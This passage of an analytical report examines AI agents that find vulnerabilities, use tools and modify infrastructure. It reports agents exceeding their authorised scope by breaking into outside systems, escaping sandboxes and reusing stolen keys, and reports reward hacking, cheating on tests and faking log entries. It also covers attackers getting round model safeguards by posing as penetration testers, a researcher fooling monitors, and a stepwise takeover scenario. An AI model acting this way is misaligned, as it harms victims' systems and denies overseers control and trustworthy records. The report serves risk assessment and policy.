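| OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | Defeated isolation with a known flaw, and reused stolen keys | Exploiting a known flaw, operating tools and modifying infrastructure |
| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed 30 July | Misconfigured evaluations | Operating tools against real systems |

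Real incidents are a poor basis for comparing models because each happened under different conditions. The UK institute made a more direct comparison in a fully simulated environment, again without OpenAI's cyber filters. It recorded how often agents carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks on targets outside the task. These attacks tamper with software that other organisations will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

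The newer model's rate was more than four times as high, but some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to overstep its task. The figures count completed attacks, so a model that attempted them equally often but failed more would have a lower rate. The earlier benchmarks showed that Astra is much better at cyber tasks than its predecessor.

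## How far have attackers got with autonomous AI systems?

Spies and criminals now direct agents at organisations on purpose, whereas nobody told the agents in OpenAI's tests to break into Hugging Face. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the scaffold and approved the main steps. The attackers worked through Claude accounts, so Anthropic could examine what they had asked for and what the model did.

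Security researchers criticised the report for lacking technical evidence. It gave other organisations no traces of the attack to look for in their own records, so they couldn't check the account. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent can carry out hundreds of scans while a person makes five decisions, and those decisions may matter more.

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in March 2026 Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, still did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

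### What attackers left in the open

The evidence for later cases is better, often because the attackers failed to protect their own files. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an online archive of 1,395 files from an attack on a government in Asia, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, the attack ran for four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then extended to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

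The attackers built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free agent programs that were not designed for hacking. Dream could not tell which model the agents ran on, but the attackers had got round its safeguards by presenting the intrusion as an authorised security test. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the attackers gave the agents decision-making software. The agents ranked possible routes themselves and reordered them as new information came in. When a technique failed, one agent searched the internet for an alternative. Agents also followed a link from the government's login site to a technical guide on how the logins worked, a decision Dream called fully autonomous.

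Taiwan's digital ministry described the attack as a mix of manual work and AI agents, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Both this and Dream's account could be true, because people may have set up a system and chosen its targets before it did most of the intrusion alone. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that somebody still had to choose whom to attack. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot determine how often people stepped in during the four days. But the ministry had detected the attack and investigated it separately, so this case is better supported than the 2025 campaign.

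A second espionage case came to light in a similar way, when the Singapore company CloudSEK found a server that hackers had accidentally left open to the internet. Satter reported for Reuters on 11 November that the hackers had taken more than 2,000 documents related to national security from Tajikistan (*Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*). The server held their instructions to a Hermes agent, including one to act as an elite security specialist who tests organisations' defences.

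CloudSEK says the hackers gave instructions to Hermes, an AI agent, which planned and ran the attacks, kept notes and wrote reports. Scouting began around mid-August, and the break-in to Tajikistan's electronic document system followed about two weeks later. The agent then wrote its own program to download and organise the files. CloudSEK links the hackers to Kazakhstan through their use of Russian, their working hours and a home internet connection there. The evidence that they used an agent is more direct, because it comes from their instructions to it.

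In July, the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found another exposed server, this time from an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an agent doing routine attack work without supervision. In Mexico, the evidence came from leaked conversations between attackers and an AI agent. Trend Micro says the agent helped the attackers compromise six government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, and that they stole data from some of them.

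Investigators are more likely to find careless attackers than careful ones. A group that secured its server could run the same software without anyone noticing, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such operations are.

### From a new patch to an attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system found on an exposed server that needed even less human direction. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system, called exploit_agent, used several models to compare popular web applications before and after a security patch. It worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a person in the loop.

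People built the system and gave it access to the models. A Russian comment in one of its files referred to it as a pilot, and data from victims suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held stolen data, but the attackers may have obtained some of it with their password-guessing scripts, so it doesn't show how often the automated exploits worked.

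The lines a patch changes usually point to the flaw, so an AI system has far less code to search than it would for a zero-day. Working from a patch is closer to reproducing known flaws, the task CyberGym tests, although Google calls it vulnerability discovery. It still helps attackers strike before organisations have installed the patch. In an example from IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), a campaign that was probably AI-assisted targeted hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut servers became public.

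Google cautions that the agent tools attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity". They produce conspicuous traffic and leave traces in code, which makes them easier to catch. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Exploit_agent automated the initial break-in, but a complete attack also involves moving through the network and taking what the attacker wants.

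### The rise in exploited zero-days

Google also reported that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. IT-Administrator gives an average of 11 a month for 2026. If that figure covers January to August, the average for the first seven months was only about 9.4, and most of the rise came in August.

One month is too short to establish a trend, and the count doesn't separate flaws that attackers found with AI from those they found without it. In May, Google announced a more specific case in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*: the first zero-day exploit it had found in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Even with AI's help, the exploit could have required a lot of human work.

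AI also produces many exploits that fail. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after patches came out on 21 October for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Help Net Security reports that defenders had to check each one. The number of published exploits, which nearly doubled between January and August, is therefore a poor guide to what attackers can do.

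### ARTEX and the FBI alert

Attackers don't need to build their own system. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, free software that uses AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. A user states an objective in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

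The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little expertise run several complex attacks at once. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT or others. Attacker-controlled copies mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and produced no observable objections when users described the work as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October because of the abuse, but other people still distribute copies.

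The FBI cites attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

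Other figures mix attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine says attackers gained access to more than 2,250 environments belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) says they attempted to sign in to that many. NDTV Profit's account fits better with iAfrica's report that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7%, though Huntress may not have found every victim.

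ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that can trigger alerts, as Google found with similar tools, but the FBI points out that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond.

### Who kept the attackers' systems running?

None of these reports clearly shows an attacker's agent rewriting its scaffold, copying its weights or setting up its own servers on its own initiative. The nearest example is a campaign that Google described in September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents helped steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. They did some of the maintenance without an operator, fixing faults and switching network addresses, but the attacker had obtained the machines and prepared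 the instructions.

Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, and the most prominent campaign stole access keys for AI models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Amazon's description of "a self-sustaining operation", which used the stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys. This resembles one part of self-proliferation as Shevlane and colleagues defined it, a model paying for its own computing power. It would be stronger evidence of self-proliferation if the agents had arranged to use the stolen keys themselves, but people may have done so.

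Stolen access to AI and computing services can be valuable, but an operation that depends on it has to keep replacing credentials as they are revoked. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant investigated cases in which fraudulent charges for AI and computing passed $100,000 in a day. In one case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) made millions of requests to AI models before someone revoked the credentials about 24 hours later.

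In other cases, people clearly changed the infrastructure. SecurityBrief describes an attacker who set up computers in a victim's cloud and requested more GPUs to run AI. Suspected North Korean hackers modified the scaffold of victims' AI coding assistants, changing the settings so that opening the assistant also installed a backdoor.

Agents can also change a victim's systems. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026) says the agents in the Taiwan operation established persistent access inside government systems. The FBI says ARTEX has been able to modify systems that distribute iPhone apps. These changes can help an intruder stay in a network or reach more victims, but they alter the agent's own infrastructure only if the agent runs on or depends on those systems.

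### Whether two capabilities are enough

Most of the confirmed harm came from agents using tools to exploit familiar weaknesses. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says that every confirmed path into Taiwan's systems relied on familiar failures, including predictable passwords and services that did not check logins properly. The agents also searched for unknown flaws, but they did not need any to get in.

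John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but much faster and at greater scale. Exploit_agent shows how vulnerability work can add to this by using each new patch to develop another way to break in. The suspected AI-developed zero-day is the clearest case of attackers going beyond known flaws, although Google found it before its planned large-scale use.

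An agent that can find vulnerabilities and operate tools is therefore enough for serious misuse, and one that can only operate tools can be enough if it has stolen credentials. The attacker can supply whatever the agent lacks, including the target, the servers and the accounts. Much of the reported harm is data theft, which human hackers have carried out on a large scale for years, but agents let a small group attack more organisations at once and leave each less time to react.

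An agent that could also maintain its own infrastructure would depend less on the attacker. The operations described here still seem to rely on people for servers and access to models, so arresting the attackers or cutting off their accounts should usually stop the operations.

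## Why is the combination argued to be worse than its parts?

An agent that could break into new systems and look after its own machines would be harder to stop than one that depends on people for servers and accounts. The argument that the combination is worse than its parts builds on this difference:

1. An agent's tools reach only the systems that its operator has connected to them. By finding a vulnerability, the agent can reach further.
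2. A vulnerability has no effect until someone uses it. An agent with tools can use it immediately.
3. The agent would normally lose this access when its run ended or when someone repaired the flaw. If it can change accounts and machines, it can keep the access for longer.
4. Logs, monitors and access rules are software too, and some of them run on infrastructure that the agent can change. It can therefore weaken the safeguards that should catch it.
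5. Each capability removes a limit on the others, so a system with all three can do harm that it could not do with only one or two.
6. If no person approves the steps, nobody may notice the early ones in time to prevent the later ones.

If these premises hold, such a system needs stronger controls than an assistant does.

Suppose an agent maintains a web shop and finds a flaw in the login system. If it can only read code, it can report the flaw. With tools, it can use the flaw to log in as an administrator until a technician fixes the flaw and changes the password. But if the agent has also created a second administrator account and switched off the alert for new accounts, it still has full access after the fix, and the technician has no sign that anything is wrong.

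### An invented example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. In a single run, an agent has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 40% chance of using its tools to gain access through a flaw, and a 10% chance of changing the infrastructure so that the access lasts. If the three stages are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

| | Find a flaw | Use it | Keep the access | All three |
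|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Each chance doubled | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6.4% |

The better agent succeeds twice as often at each of the three stages, so it completes the whole chain eight times as often. A developer who tested the stages separately would see each result double and could miss the eightfold rise. The rise can't continue at that rate, because another doubling would put the second stage's success rate at 160%.

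The whole chain is also less likely to succeed than any single stage, so multiplying their probabilities doesn't by itself make the combination worse. The combination becomes worrying if the harm at the end is much greater, or if the agent gets many attempts. If each run has a 0.8% chance of success, a thousand independent runs would produce eight successes on average and have a 99.97% chance of at least one. A hundred runs would have a 55% chance of at least one, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test.

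### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the stages' success rates would give the exact overall rate, without assuming independence, if each rate were measured among runs that had passed the earlier stages. But testers usually measure the stages separately. For example, ExploitGym gives the agent a flaw to exploit, and many replication tests give it access to the weights.

Separate success rates are a poor guide to how often one run succeeds at all three stages. That figure could be anywhere from zero, if the successes never coincided, to 10%, if every run that kept its access had also found and used a flaw. Skill at one stage probably correlates with skill at the others, which would make the true figure higher than 0.8%. But an agent that uses a flaw conspicuously may alert someone before it can secure its access, which would lower the figure.

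Runs also depend on one another, because many face the same defences. Suppose one sandbox in ten has a flaw that agents can use, and 8% of runs in such a sandbox complete the chain. The average success rate is still 0.8%, but a thousand runs in one sandbox now have only about a 10% chance of any success, because nine sandboxes in ten have no such flaw. In a sandbox with the flaw, about 80 of the thousand runs would succeed.

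Agents that share their work weaken the assumption further. In OpenAI's July incident, an agent could start from tools and credentials that others had posted, so it didn't have to complete every stage itself. One rare success could then help hundreds of later runs, but the simple calculation treats each run as a separate attempt.

### The study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In March 2026, researchers published a study of an extreme form of the combination, which they called a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA would start and carry out entire operations against well-defended networks, over weeks or longer, without human supervision.

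Under the researchers' definition, a HACCA must reach at least the middle level of a five-level skill scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That level corresponds to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The lowest level is an amateur with $1,000 and several days, and the highest is a leading state's top-priority operation, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. OpenAI's July agents showed all three capabilities but did not meet this definition, partly because their attack lasted only days and they depended on OpenAI's computers.

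The study lists five core tactics that would keep a HACCA running. Some evidence already exists for each, but all of it has important limits.

| Core tactic | Nearest evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and maintain infrastructure | Palisade Research's agent installed working copies of itself on three machines | Researchers supplied the weights and suitable targets |
| Coordinate many agents | About 1,200 OpenAI agents used an improvised message board | They often overwrote each other's work |
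| Acquire computing power and money | ARTEX agents stole access keys for AI models | People may have arranged how the agents used the keys |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own records | The known false entries were small tests |
| Adapt and improve | Experimental agents rewrote their scaffolds and scored higher | Developers had built them to do so |

An agent working without people would need all five. A person directing the agent could take over some of them, for instance by renting the servers, but each step would give investigators another chance to trace the attack. The researchers think this could push attackers to give their agents more autonomy.

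### A new tool or a new actor

As a new tool, a HACCA would let its owner do more of what hackers already do. One group could run work that now takes a large organisation, and agents could change tactics during an attack, whereas ordinary malware follows fixed instructions. The harm would still depend on what the owner wanted, and pressure on the owner could limit it.

A HACCA that became a new actor would keep operating after its owner had permanently lost the ability to direct, change or stop it. The study describes three ways the owner could lose control. The agent might pursue something other than its assigned goal, an enemy might take it over, or several agents might interact in ways nobody planned. Attacks without AI have also spread further than their makers intended. For example, Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, infected computers in several other countries.

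The ability to modify infrastructure matters more for an AI system acting independently than for one used as a tool, because an independent system has no owner to supply its machines and accounts. The researchers considered loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs, because the systems would have to support themselves and keep pursuing their own aims while others tried to shut them down.

### The estimate of 2028–2030

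The researchers estimated when HACCAs might become feasible by extending existing trends in time horizons. They chose a target of about 192 hours, roughly a month of human work, at a 50% success rate.

METR's measurements gave the earlier date. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks. Reaching 192 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives a date in the last quarter of 2028. The later date came from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, on which the horizon was 1 hour and 20 minutes around mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there takes about 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives a date in the second quarter of 2030.

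The researchers called this a naive extrapolation, and its most important input, the doubling time, soon changed. With the later doubling times of 4.2 months for software and 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the same calculation gives roughly the third quarter of 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. This update is rough because the institute measured its newer rate at 80% reliability, while the study's target is 50%. The rate could change again. Zvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic in November that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

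Requiring greater reliability makes the date later. GPT-5.2's horizon falls to 55 minutes at an 80% success rate. From there, at the original seven-month doubling time, software agents would reach the one-month target in about mid-2030 instead of late 2028. Even 80% may be too low for steps that an attacker can attempt only once. But an agent that can easily retry could become dangerous before it reaches the target.

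The measurements have become less certain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The study's target lies between the two figures, so the model was either about four doublings short of it or already past it. METR considered neither figure robust.

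An agent that can complete long software tasks would not necessarily be a HACCA, because those tasks leave out much of what a long attack requires, such as staying hidden for months, coordinating many agents and adapting to an opponent. If a HACCA needs all of these abilities, the one that improves most slowly will determine when it becomes feasible. A one-month target may also be too short, and the researchers calculated that a six-month target would move their range to 2030–2032. The estimate is therefore more useful as a reason to prepare early than as a forecast.

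### METR's means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied less on extrapolation, because it examined agents that companies were already using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored their agents.

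METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defined as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It divided the question into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). These resemble Huang and colleagues' motive, capability and monitoring evasion, but METR made an overall judgement instead of multiplying scores.

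METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects, including searches for vulnerabilities, that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Such an agent might break into a system easily but fail to stay hidden.

The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some left their sandboxes, and some tried to hide what they had done. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or appear to finish, them. It knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme actions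 to gain long-term power.

The 44 incidents came from public reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests, so they show what agents have done but not how often. OpenAI has published one rate, an estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' real coding tasks. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 25 cases daily, few of which would involve an attempt to escape or gain access.

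More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December, the safety company Gray Swan published results for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest rate came from one of the most capable cyber models, so greater ability doesn't have to bring more cheating. However, a model that rarely cheats in these scenarios could still often attack systems without permission.

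To study a misbehaving model's opportunities, METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic to act as one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says he spent three weeks there and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered his notes and planning, they would have caught him almost immediately. AI agents would have found evading the monitors much harder, because the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language when a task was hard, and a monitor can read that reasoning.

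METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

The July incident fits this conclusion fairly well. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access repeatedly and without much difficulty, but they left plenty of evidence and lost their accounts once responders prioritised removing them. It was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because the agents took these actions during runs that OpenAI had launched and authorised.

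### How far to trust METR's assessment

The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which made it more independent than many earlier outside evaluations. But they could redact their own private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR admits that it depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These limits make the report more useful as evidence about the industry as a whole than for comparing companies.

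METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report was much narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Their review covered one company without new access to its models, so it can't show whether rogue deployments became more robust across the industry. METR had deeper access for its November study of Anthropic, but that study examined how much AI was speeding up research.

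### Was it just poor security?

Critics of the argument can explain the 2026 incidents as ordinary security failures. OpenAI isolated its agents poorly and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, ran them with reduced safeguards. Running the test without a network connection would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If better security would have prevented the incidents, they may not justify a new category of risk.

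Poor security explains why the attempts succeeded, but not why the agents made them. An ordinary program that can't reach a file stops and reports an error, whereas these agents looked for another way in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* therefore compares the incident with a list of warning signs for loss of control. It notes that the agents had no legitimate basis for reaching the open internet, let alone Hugging Face's live servers.

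Routine repairs were also not enough to keep agents off the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the package service after the June break-in, but agents got back online within days through other flaws. The objection is stronger for Anthropic's misconfigured tests, but even there the agents attacked the systems they reached.

### Does "rogue" mislabel the behaviour?

A rogue employee knows the rules and chooses to break them, but an AI system may not make any such choice. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A more specific objection is that the agents were doing what training had taught them. OpenAI's own explanation, that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, supports this.

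The objection is a good reason to avoid the word and to hold the companies that trained and deployed the agents responsible, but it doesn't make the behaviour less dangerous. If training rewards agents for getting round restrictions, many copies of a model will share the tendency, so a developer can't dismiss one incident as the fault of a single bad agent.

The behaviour can also be described without attributing any wishes to the agents. Moody mentions that OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator with an account whose name replaced one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. A person checking the list of editors could easily have missed the false account.

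### A difference of degree

Treating the combination as a distinct risk may seem arbitrary, because assistants already use tools and an operator can turn some assistants into autonomous agents by changing a setting.

Differences of degree can still have very different consequences. The risk of a car crash rises smoothly with speed, but towns set speed limits because the harm at 80 kilometres an hour is much greater than at 30. The HACCA paper similarly sets its threshold at the level where attacks could seriously damage well-defended targets, while acknowledging that weaker systems also matter.

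The objection does rule out calling the combination a separate kind of AI. The label covers both an agent in a sealed sandbox and one with administrator access to a training cluster, so an assessment has to consider how much access an agent has as well as its capabilities.

### Do the same skills help defenders?

Defenders need to find flaws too, and they can start with advantages such as access to their own source code. New Kerala (2026) reports that Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House hearing in June that an agent that finds zero-days can protect people or expose them, depending on who controls it. Google's Sandra Joyce also warned at the hearing that attackers could exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

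The benefit to defenders extends beyond finding flaws to repairing them. An agent running on a company's servers would use all three capabilities if it found a flaw in those servers, tested a repair and installed it overnight. A ban on the combination would also rule out this agent, even though the agent could close the gap that Joyce described.

This is a serious objection to treating the combination as harmful in itself, but it doesn't apply to every organisation. The HACCA researchers point out that regional utilities and healthcare providers have struggled to adopt even current security practices, so they may also be slow to adopt defensive agents. Better defence also only partly addresses loss of control. The overnight repair agent could itself exceed its task, and its owner would have given it administrator access to the systems it was supposed to protect.

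### Could an agent stay independent?

The largest gap in the evidence is that no agent is known to have run for long on computing power that it obtained and kept against people's wishes. The HACCA paper estimates that an initial setup could need tens to hundreds of high-end processors, plus machines to run the agents and a network to hide their traffic.

These costs will probably fall. The researchers cite a trend in which models that fit on one high-end gaming processor match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. But a smaller model that matches a leading one on general tests may still be worse at hacking or hiding, and cheap hardware doesn't stop defenders from finding the agent.

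Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, argues that agents might not need independent infrastructure at all. In an essay published that August, which gave her personal views, she described how they could use the AI company's own computers:

1. Agents establish a hidden deployment inside the company.
2. They compromise the systems that should detect and remove it.
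3. The company continues to supply computing power and train better models, which agents draw into the deployment.
4. The company hands more of its work to these agents, until they control the development of later models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, which makes it possible for the agents to seize power.

Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be able to establish a lasting hidden deployment within six months (by about the end of February 2027), but she did not predict a takeover by then. She judged that the July incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full takeover. That comparison reflects the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their plans and their use of deception, and is not a probability of takeover.

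Her scenario avoids the problem of obtaining hardware, but it requires the agents to stay hidden, and METR had found stealth to be one of their weaknesses. Cotra replies that the July agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, not people, so they didn't show how well agents could hide if they tried. Given this, it is reasonable not to be reassured by how easily investigators could follow those agents, but her reply isn't evidence that agents would succeed at hiding from people.

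Each later step in Cotra's scenario also needs its own evidence. The agents' plans lasted beyond individual runs but still concerned a test score, and the investigators' report does not show a lasting aim to control OpenAI. A company that found a hidden deployment could stop training, replace its credentials and examine its models before continuing. The scenario therefore depends on people failing to notice the deployment for a long time, or noticing it and failing to act.

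### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for treating AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, which can change society profoundly but usually over decades. They reject the assumption that AI will escape ordinary forms of control. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, particularly where errors are dangerous, which gives them time to restrict an agent's access, monitor it and add ways to stop it.

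On this view, an ability becomes dangerous only when people connect it to something important. A model that could misuse administrator access can't do so until somebody grants the access or leaves a way to take it. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. Ordinary weaknesses such as exposed credentials contributed heavily to the incidents, and OpenAI later found far fewer compromises in experiments that used the instructions and scaffold of its commercial products.

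Slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection inside AI companies because they use their newest models immediately and have reasons to give them broad access. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred controls could work there too, but only if the company applied them before giving the agents access.

Cotra and defenders of the normal-technology view therefore disagree mainly about what happens after the first warning signs. Each failure makes the next one less likely if companies respond by restricting access and improving their monitoring, but if they keep handing over work faster than they can check it, each new model starts with more access than the last. OpenAI did some of both in 2026. It resumed cyber tests in early July, days after finding that agents had taken over its package service, but strengthened its controls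 after July.

### Which steps of the argument survive?

Strong evidence supports the claims that finding flaws extends an agent's reach and that tools let it turn a flaw into real effects. OpenAI's agents did both when they broke into Hugging Face. Attackers have also succeeded with fewer capabilities, so a system can require strict controls before it has all three.

Infrastructure changes can let an agent's access survive the defenders' response for days. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used secret keys left by earlier agents to restore administrator access, two weeks after the company thought it had shut them out. Nobody has shown that an agent can keep such access for months against people who know about it and are trying to remove it.

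Agents have weakened safeguards only to a limited extent. They made false entries in their records and stole a monitoring tool's credentials, which shows that they can sometimes gain access to safeguards. In both cases, investigators still had enough evidence to discover what had happened. This step in the argument would be much stronger if agents had prevented monitors from seeing their actions and continued unnoticed.

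The evidence so far better supports the claim that the combination is harder to stop than the claim that it does more damage. Human attackers using agents have stolen far more data than OpenAI's agents did. But a company can't deter an agent with the threat of arrest, and closing one account may not stop it if it has already created another.

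## Where do developers and laws draw the line?

Calling for stronger controls on some AI systems has little practical effect until someone decides which systems qualify. Developers do this with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

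OpenAI sets two levels for each kind. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to such harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

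### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels

A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find zero-days and write working exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

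The Critical level therefore already combines finding vulnerabilities with acting autonomously. A model that excelled at finding flaws but needed an expert to write each exploit would not meet the first definition.

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

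### What counts as self-improvement

The self-improvement thresholds measure how much a model speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. Signs of this would include an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

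The only infrastructure modification these thresholds cover is helping to build a successor. Creating administrator accounts or switching off logs doesn't speed up research, so an agent could do both without moving closer to the High threshold.

OpenAI covers such behaviour under its "research categories", which are abilities it studies but has not set thresholds for. One covers an agent that copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown. Another covers undermining safeguards, for example by planting vulnerabilities in the code meant to restrain the model. A third covers carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its explanations of how autonomy and replication could cause severe harm were not yet developed enough to set full thresholds.

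The replication category covers only harm that a model can cause without also using abilities from the three main categories. An agent that copied itself by hacking each new machine, as Palisade Research's did, would therefore seem to fall under cybersecurity instead. This may avoid counting one ability twice, but it leaves the combination of hacking and self-replication without its own category.

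OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. If a model with long-range autonomy is rated High or Critical in any main category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, but the model's level stays the same.

### A second framework for legal duties

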